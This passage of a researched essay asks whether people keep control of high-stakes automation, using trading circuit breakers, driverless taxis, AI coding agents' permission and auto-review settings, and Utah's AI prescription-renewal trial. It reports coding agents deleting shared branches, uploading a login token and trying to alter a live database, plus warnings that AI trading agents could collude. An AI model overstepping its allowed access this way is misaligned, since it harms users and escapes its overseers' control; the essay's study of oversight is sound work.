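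The rules mainly restored limits set in advance and a way to stop trading. Pauses trigger automatically at percentages that people chose beforehand, but they give people a few minutes to cancel orders or switch off a faulty program.

Pauses also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, the price bands triggered almost 1,300 pauses, which made it harder to price funds that held the paused stocks. The market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, but it is hard to know how far prices would have fallen without it.

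Soft blocks preserve human approval for the few orders a firm chooses to hold for review, but this approval can become a formality. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London tried to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. For the rest, the trader overrode a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. A program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

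### Lost control, or control at another level

There is a good case that people lost control of trading. The great majority of orders go out without anyone approving them, and a firm that required approval would quickly fall behind its competitors. Competition also gives firms a reason to loosen the limits, because a tight limit sometimes blocks a profitable trade. FINRA still finds brokers that set unreasonable limits or leave certain types of order out of their checks. The price bands also apply only during regular trading hours.

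Approving single orders would have given people little control over the largest losses. Knight's 4 million trades were dangerous only in total, so a limit on the total addresses the danger directly. For accidents of this kind, control is better described as having moved from single orders to the total, where people can exercise it, although Knight had failed to build the limit it needed.

Whether trading fits the order claim depends on how one measures the stakes. Programs took over decisions worth a few pounds each, as the claim predicts, but through those decisions they could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in a morning. A rule that reserved only large orders for people would not have addressed this risk. Trading is also strong evidence that people hand over decisions when a machine can make them faster and more cheaply. It is weaker evidence against the persistence claim, because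 people at many firms still decide how much money to put at risk.

Limits on positions and prices work only against harms that show up in positions and prices. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that AI trading agents could collude. Colluding agents could keep trading slightly too expensive for years without triggering a pause.

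Hall also fears that such agents could amplify swings in prices. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, had raised a similar concern in June about agents that react in unison, and said they might need new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank is exploring "kill switches" for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). If people operate these switches, they may have only minutes to work out which agents to turn off. Knight's staff couldn't work out in 45 minutes which of their own eight servers to turn off.

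## Driverless taxis

Driving is a higher-stakes task to automate than trading, because a faulty driving program can kill someone within a second, while a faulty trading program loses money, often a few dollars at a time. American road accidents killed 36,640 people in 2025, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. Even so, driverless taxis now carry passengers in parts of some American cities.

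The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It served the public in 14 cities in September, according to Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In California, it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, or about 357,000 a week, according to regulators' data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The national total is less certain. California accounts for about 55% of all the driverless miles Waymo has published, which suggests very roughly 650,000 rides a week nationally. The title of Herger (2026), *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, includes a higher, tentative figure, equivalent to more than 900,000 a week.

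### From a safety driver to an empty seat

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. Its test cars carried a safety driver, an employee who watched the road and took over if the software made a mistake. In 2013 Google let other employees commute in cars that drove themselves on freeways while they supervised. Cameras showed people using their phones, putting on makeup and, in one case, sleeping. The psychologists' volunteers had similarly stopped checking a reliable machine. Google dropped the idea of selling a car that needed supervision and worked on one that needed no driver.

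Waymo began testing cars with nobody at the wheel in a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, in 2017, and opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020. Arizona imposed few requirements, though from March 2018 a company had to certify that its cars would obey traffic law and could stop safely if the system failed. California requires a separate permit for each step from testing to public rides.

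| California permit | When Waymo got it | What the company must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | 2014 | Trained drivers, $5 million of insurance and reports of crashes |
| Testing without a driver | 2018 | Earlier tests in similar conditions, a remote link to the car and a plan for dealing with police |
| Commercial use | 2021 with a safety driver, 2022 without | Test results and evidence that the car is safe for the public |
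| Fares for driverless rides | August 2023 | A passenger safety plan and regular data on rides |

A company has to remove the driver before it can build up a long driverless record, so the evidence for each step came mostly from the step before. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo drove only about 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020. Human drivers there would have had about 0.14 injury crashes over that distance, so even a perfect record was almost no evidence of safety. Waymo relied instead on millions of miles with safety drivers and on simulations of what would have happened if they had not taken over.

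Waymo also simulated fatal crashes from the Phoenix area. It reports that its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these simulations only test situations that people got wrong, so they can't reveal new kinds of mistakes that a machine might make.

In its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind people typically report to the police. Human drivers would have had about four, so the difference could easily have been luck. Six months later, before strong statistical evidence was available, California let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. The city's fire department, whose crews the cars had obstructed, had objected.

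Waymo didn't offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025. Freeways are in some ways easier than city streets because they have no crossings and hardly any pedestrians, but crashes there happen at much higher speeds. This supports the claim that riskier tasks are automated later better than most of the earlier cases do, because the riskier driving came later even though it was not obviously harder. The support isn't conclusive, because freeways are harder in at least one way. A car that can't handle a situation can stop fairly safely on a quiet street but not in the middle of a freeway.

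Waymo repeats some of these stages in new places. Its first taxis in Munich won't drive themselves, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

### The Uber and Cruise crashes

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking so that false alarms would not cause sudden stops. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

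That left the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, as the main protection against a software error. She had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. Federal investigators blamed her inattention and Uber's poor oversight of its safety drivers. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

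A taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had no safety driver when it injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit her first and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. It then tried to pull over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Almost any human driver would have kept the car stopped after running somebody over.

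California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented the accident by leaving out the dragging. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video, but an inquiry it commissioned found that connection problems had disrupted the video and that staff hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal regulators. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024.

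Uber's and Cruise's self-driving programmes each ended after one notorious crash. Uber, which sold its self-driving business in 2020, had kept a person in charge of the car, but in practice that person provided little protection. Cruise had removed the person, but the state could still take all of its taxis off the road, and did so within about three weeks of the crash.

### Waymo's crash record

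By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance, calculated from Waymo's published crash rates and reductions.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
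| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% |

Waymo's crash counts come from federally required reports and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human crash rates come from police records for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human rate for injury crashes because about 32% of them go unreported.

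Waymo did this comparison itself, and a defender of it, interviewed in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, agreed that it would be more credible from somebody else. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, has since done its own comparison. Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS read the reports of 736 crashes that involved self-driving cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024, and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

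The IIHS study still depends on mileage that Waymo supplied, and its results vary by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. Collision Repair Mag notes that the Austin figure is based on only about 555,000 miles. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash, but they probably also differ because IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to dense districts, where people crash more often.

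Average drivers are also an easy standard to beat, because they include drunk drivers and people in old cars with few safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that partly accounts for this. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The analysis doesn't compare Waymo with sober professional drivers, whose jobs it is taking.

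The campaign group Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's taxis and other hired cars and concluded that Waymo has more crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Miller, who writes a transport newsletter, argues that this is wrong. Comparing different cities is risky because, in Waymo's data, human drivers in San Francisco have serious crashes almost four times as often as those in Phoenix.

Hubbard also reports that Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their recent miles in California without a passenger. This must lower the number of injuries somewhat, since there is nobody inside an empty car to get hurt. But airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%.

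There isn't enough data yet to tell whether Waymo reduces deaths. At the average American rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would lead to about three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New Republic that Waymo would need a billion miles. Waymo also says it doesn't have enough. The large drop in serious injuries suggests that deaths will fall too, but every car runs much the same software, so one bad update could cause many crashes at once. The data also includes little freeway driving and no driving in significant snow.

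Overall, there is strong evidence that Waymo has far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers in these cities. This evidence doesn't extend to other companies, because none of them publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

### When a car asks for help

A Waymo car that can't interpret a situation sends a remote assistant a question, perhaps with a list of possible answers. The assistant looks through the car's cameras and replies, and the software can accept or reject the advice. Nobody watches the car continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, about one for every 43. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car remotely.

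*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he questioned refused to reveal how often their staff step in. Waymo's staffing limits how much time its assistants can spend on each ride. With 70 people on duty around the clock, they have about 11,800 hours a week. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so they could have spent an average of at most 1.8 minutes on each. That is too little time for people to be secretly driving the cars, but enough to answer a brief question on every trip.

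Some of the questions that driverless taxis send to remote assistants affect safety. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, the car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

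Markey's office cites the incident in criticising Waymo for placing about half of its assistants in the Philippines, where they don't need an American driving licence, but this assistant was in Michigan. The incident is better evidence that human approval can make a cautious machine less safe. It doesn't show that the car would have done better alone, because other Waymo cars had passed school buses, leading the company to recall 3,067 vehicles the previous month to update their software.

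Remote assistants can't prevent a crash that develops in a second or two. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, the software applied the brakes. An assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### Tesla's route

Tesla sold automation to the public while keeping the customer responsible for driving. It introduced Autopilot in 2015, and in 2020 it began letting selected customers use a more capable system, Full Self-Driving, on city streets. Despite the name, drivers still had to watch the road constantly as of March 2026. Because a person was legally the driver, Tesla didn't need the permits California requires for driverless cars.

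Tesla's approach let it collect experience from a huge number of cars, but it relied on drivers to supervise the system, which Google had found people were bad at. In 2024 federal regulators linked 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of Autopilot. The following year a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for one death and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026 it began offering some rides without that employee. Tesla's remote staff have more control than Waymo's assistants, since they are allowed to drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour, according to Senator Ed Markey's office.

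Waymo argues that gradually improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver is a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads this as an attack on Tesla. Waymo is not a neutral judge, and Tesla's move to unsupervised rides shows that gradual improvement can lead to a driverless service, though outsiders can't tell how safe that service is without comparable mileage.

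### Was this a loss of control?

Driverless taxis contradict the persistence claim more directly than stock trading does. Each decision to brake or turn can be a matter of life and death, and in cities where Waymo operates, people have let a machine make these decisions even though human drivers were available and had time to act.

The review threshold explains why a company would want to remove the safety driver. If a safety driver costs $30 an hour and the car averages 15 miles an hour, supervision costs $2 a mile. Waymo has one injury crash about every 1.5 million miles, so even a safety driver who prevented every one would cost about $3 million per crash prevented. Safety drivers would prevent far fewer, since in many of these crashes another driver runs into the Waymo car. Saving that wage hasn't made the business profitable yet. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion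 on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

Unlike Patriot crews, who gradually lost control without deciding to, Waymo removed the driver openly and one area at a time, and in California it needed a permit for each stage. People still decide where the cars may go, and officials can suspend a service, as they did with Cruise. Setting limits in advance is a form of human control, and it may protect passengers better than a bored safety driver would.

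That control depends on honest and complete information. Cruise withheld the most important fact about its worst accident, and federal rules still don't require companies to report their mileage. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says the current data "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously. If Waymo stopped publishing its mileage, regulators would find it much harder to notice if its cars were getting worse.

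New York offers some support for the claim that high-stakes tasks stay under human control as automation improves. The state still required a person at the wheel in early 2026, and in February Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow driverless taxis outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature. By then there was good evidence that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers elsewhere, so technical limits alone don't explain the rule. However, taxi drivers and their unions had strongly opposed the change, and driverless taxis would put their livelihoods at risk even if the cars never crashed.

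## AI coding agents

A programmer can stop approving an AI coding agent's actions by changing one setting, whereas Waymo needed a separate permit from California for each step towards driverless operation. The companies that sell these agents can see which setting people choose, so their data is unusually direct evidence of how people give up control.

### From approving each command to letting the agent run

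A coding agent is an AI model with tools for working on software. Suppose a programmer asks one to find out why a shop's website charges some customers twice. The agent searches for the code that handles payments, reads it and edits it. It runs the shop's tests, reads any error messages and tries again until the tests pass. It may then open a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can review before somebody merges them into the shared code. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, can also use a browser where its user is already logged in, schedule its own future work and delegate to up to a thousand copies of itself.

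A person can check the agent's actions while it works and review its code once it has finished. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for approving actions carelessly, because some actions do damage that never shows up in the code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists examples from the company's own records. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and in a third, an agent tried to alter a live database.

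Users can choose among several levels of permission.

| Permission | What the agent does without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Ask every time | Reads files |
| Allow some types of action | Also takes actions of a type that the user has approved |
| Sandbox | Works freely inside a closed-off area, such as one folder with no internet connection |
| Automated review | Takes any action that a separate AI model approves |
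| Full access | Takes any action |

Claude Code starts with the strictest of these and asks before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI's Codex starts in a sandbox and asks before doing anything outside it. The user can then approve the action once, or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. With full access, the only human control during the work is supervision, which requires the user to be watching.

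### Anthropic's usage data

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed two sets of records. One was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or sending a message. These came from the service other companies use to build Claude into their products, so they cover many kinds of agent, but the researchers could see only one action at a time. The other set came from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, though nearly all of these sessions involved programming.

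Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic explains this as people moving from approving each action to supervising the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but an interruption isn't always a sign of careful supervision. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrections. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

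The rise in unapproved sessions may partly reflect who keeps using the tool. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. New users also begin with a setting that requires approvals, and some may take a while to change it.

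Claude Code's longest periods of unattended work grew quickly between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was steady across model releases, which suggests that users' growing trust or ambition contributed to it. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

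Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, programmers are keeping some control by choice, as the persistence claim predicts. But one comparison behind this conclusion is weak. Anthropic compared how long the agent ran with an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Users have good reason to check an agent that fails half the time. METR's figure is also the time a person would need, not the agent's running time, and Anthropic acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable.

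Some of the remaining human control depends on the agent stopping to ask for input. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. A user who relies on these questions has less control if the agent fails to ask when it should.

### Complexity is not the same as stakes

To see whether people gave agents less freedom on dangerous work, the researchers had Claude rate each of the 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. They then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. These are some of the groups they singled out for high risk or high autonomy.

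| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that computer systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The order claim predicts this pattern. Few groups of actions in the whole sample combined high risk with high autonomy. One that did, planting hidden code to steal access keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, but Anthropic expects that many such actions were security tests.

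Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. These averages don't show whether people were overseeing the irreversible actions, because all of the roughly 8,000 irreversible actions could have been among the 27% with nobody apparently involved. A better test would compare how often people were involved in reversible and irreversible actions.

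Irreversible actions may be rare more because agents are used mostly for programming than because of caution. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. They can also run it to see whether it works, while checking an agent's legal or medical work may take a lot of effort. Agents may have spread first in programming because the work is easy to check.

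Anthropic found that people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. This seems to contradict the order claim, but a complex task need not be a high-stakes one. Deleting the only copy of a customer database takes a single line of code. Writing a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, is very complex, but the programmer can throw away a bad result. Anthropic's complex category included tasks like this as well as dangerous ones, such as finding ways to attack software through flaws its makers don't know about, so the gap doesn't show that people left the most dangerous work unsupervised.

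The evidence suggests that people supervise agents less when checking takes more effort. A task with hundreds of steps would need hundreds of approvals, so the effort rises even if the stakes stay the same. Anthropic also thinks that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give fewer approvals anyway.

*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating stakes from complexity by surveying 448 Microsoft developers about where they did and did not want AI involved in their work. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to accept AI acting on their behalf. When a task was mentally demanding, they were more willing to let AI make decisions. Accountability isn't the same as stakes, since people can be accountable for trivial tasks, but they presumably feel it more when a mistake would matter. The two pressures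 conflict when a task is both consequential and exhausting, and a tired reviewer could do the most harm on such tasks.

Developers' stated preferences may differ from their behavior. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. About 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, as the order claim predicts. Yet 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

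Developers were somewhat more careful with sensitive actions. Only 21% often approved requests to read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for requests to use the internet or connected tools. But the 65 developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm if it failed approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the others did. This is the opposite of what the order claim predicts, though these developers may have had other safeguards, such as more thorough testing, that made each approval seem less important.

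The freedom developers gave their coding agents varied more from person to person than from one kind of work to another. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities, such as testing, planning and security work, accounted for only 2.1%. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact figures may not apply to programmers in general. Still, if personal habit matters this much, an employer can't assume that its staff will supervise agents more closely on high-stakes work.

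### What the usage data miss

Claude classified the records in Anthropic's study, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting those records by hand. In the cases they could check, Claude sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. The 73% figure is therefore an upper bound on how often a person seemed to be involved. But customers may have reviewed an agent's work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

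The researchers also couldn't reliably tell real actions from tests, and the sample gives extra weight to agents that take many steps. Rating actions one at a time can also miss cases where harmless-looking actions add up to serious harm, as Knight Capital's trades did. Anthropic sells agents and used the study to argue against rules requiring people to approve every action, so it is not a neutral judge of how well the alternatives work.

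The study ends in early 2026, and people have since delegated much larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed OpenAI's records for Codex. Its weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. These figures don't show how risky the work was or how often people approved actions, but someone running three agents can't watch each of them continuously.

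Stack Overflow's April survey, *Agents on a leash* (2026), gives a more cautious picture. It reports that 59% of its 1,100 respondents used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. But 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to a system. These results are compatible with Anthropic's figure of over 40% for experienced users, because Anthropic counted sessions, and a fairly small group of heavy users can account for many of them. Most respondents also answered before automated review was widely available.

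### Handing approvals to software

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor introduced settings in which an AI model takes over most approvals. Anthropic released auto mode as a trial on 24 March and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex in April. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, also calls its version Auto-review, and it is now the default for new users.

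Cursor, Anthropic and OpenAI all give approval fatigue as a reason for automated review. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading repeated prompts carefully, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI add in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that some people approve commands they don't understand, while others become so frustrated that they switch to full access. Automated review gives people who had already switched a check they didn't have before.

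The 93% figure is weak evidence of inattention, because an attentive person would also accept 93% of requests if that many were reasonable. How users respond to the dangerous requests would be more informative. Wu and colleagues provide better evidence, because their respondents admitted approving actions without close review and the researchers had no agent to sell. The companies benefit commercially from fewer interruptions, since an agent that doesn't stop can do more paid work.

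Auto-review has removed most requests for approval. In an example from OpenAI's own use of Codex, an agent that took 10,000 actions interrupted its user three times with Auto-review, when it would have done so 720 times under manual approval. By the end of April, OpenAI's staff used Auto-review for more than half of their work in the Codex desktop app, measured by the amount of text the models processed. Cursor reports that about 7% of conversations in its own Auto-review mode include at least one interruption.

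Cursor designed its setting around the order claim. Gomes and McPeak want agents to "move freely when the stakes are low" and slow down when an action could have serious consequences. But software now determines which actions those are. A user who approved each request manually could notice an unexpectedly dangerous one if they were paying attention, but with automated review they see it only if the software passes it on. OpenAI also lets its automated reviewer approve high-risk actions when the user has given enough authorisation, so these actions don't always need a person's approval at the time.

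This is only moderately strong evidence against the persistence claim. Programmers stopped approving many actions themselves without first seeing proof that a machine could judge those actions as well as an attentive person, partly because they were barely checking what they approved. Anthropic says that auto mode is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure because of the risk of mistakes. A better automated reviewer would weaken that reason. Trębacz and colleagues want agents eventually to have the same permissions as employees, which they thought might be possible as soon as late 2026. Employees' permissions are also limited, but nobody approves each command they run.

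### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month, and did not cap spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

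| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month, when AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the company had more active developers and each produced more. The number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

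People were reviewing more pull requests than ever, but they couldn't keep up as the total tripled. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so roughly nine times as many went without human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. These reviewers had less time for each decision, though silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since good code may need no comment.

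The output target made review harder to justify, because an hour spent checking one pull request delayed others that counted towards the target. Pull requests that received written comments from a person also took longer to finish. The slowest tenth of these took at least 63 hours before the surge and about 73 hours in 2026. The company could have accepted slower growth or moved more engineers to reviewing, but it relied mostly on automated review and later began approving some changes automatically.

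He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that people were about equally likely to review both kinds. Human review had declined across the company's work as a whole. The study doesn't show whether people kept reviewing the most dangerous changes, such as those to payments or security, so it is much better evidence of pressure on review than of what happens to high-stakes decisions.

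A company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target isn't typical, but human review is also sparse in public code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a set from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that growing numbers of pull requests may push teams to use AI for review.

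*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, but fewer than 30% of pull requests from people who appeared to run fleets of agents. Part of that gap predates the agents, because the same kind of contributor had only about 50% of their pull requests reviewed in early 2024. The smaller gap in review rates between AI-written and other pull requests, typically about 8 percentage points, disappears when each contributor is weighted separately, so a few prolific people may account for it.

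The decline in human review hasn't caused an obvious collapse in quality at the company He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo a merged change, fell slightly. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but total pull requests per developer rose to about 1.8 times theirs. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same place.

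There are several possible explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught as many errors as people did, or hurried human reviews may never have caught many. Reverts may also be too crude a measure, since they miss defects nobody has noticed and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. They are also least informative about the highest-stakes mistakes, since reverting code that leaked customers' data, for example, doesn't get the data back.

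## AI agents that renew prescriptions and spend money

Programmers can usually undo an AI agent's coding mistakes, but a prescribing mistake can't be undone once the patient has taken the drug. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from the health-technology company Doctronic renews prescriptions. In September Meta and OpenAI launched personal agents that can spend their users' money. The Utah trial provides better evidence about human control because it has run longer and the state has published its contract and some early results.

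### One renewal, step by step

The trial covers people in Utah who already have a prescription from a licensed clinician. The patient proves their identity on Doctronic's website and photographs the label or the pill bottle. The system compares the photograph with Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions. It then asks whether the drug is working, whether it is causing side effects, what else the patient takes and whether their health has changed. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose. The patient pays $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

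State officials and Doctronic signed the contract in October 2025. It is online as the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The contract requires the system to pass a case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

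The contract lists 192 drugs, most of them for common conditions such as high blood pressure, depression and allergies. It excludes controlled substances, the legal category that includes opioids. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. But the original list included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner can cause severe bleeding, but refusing to renew one can also be dangerous, because a patient who runs out may have a stroke.

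Starting with renewals fits the claim that lower-stakes tasks are automated first, since a clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. Doctronic's proposal describes routine renewals as lower-risk, but it also gives two other reasons for starting with them: they take up a lot of doctors' time, and they suited what its system could already do.

### How many decisions doctors check

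Utah has since approved other trials. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric drugs, and Nolla Health's system issues initial prescriptions for acne creams and gels. In all three trials, doctors approve every prescription at first, later check prescriptions only after the system has issued them, and finally check only a sample.

| Company | Doctors approve in advance | Doctors check every case afterwards | Later checks |
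|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
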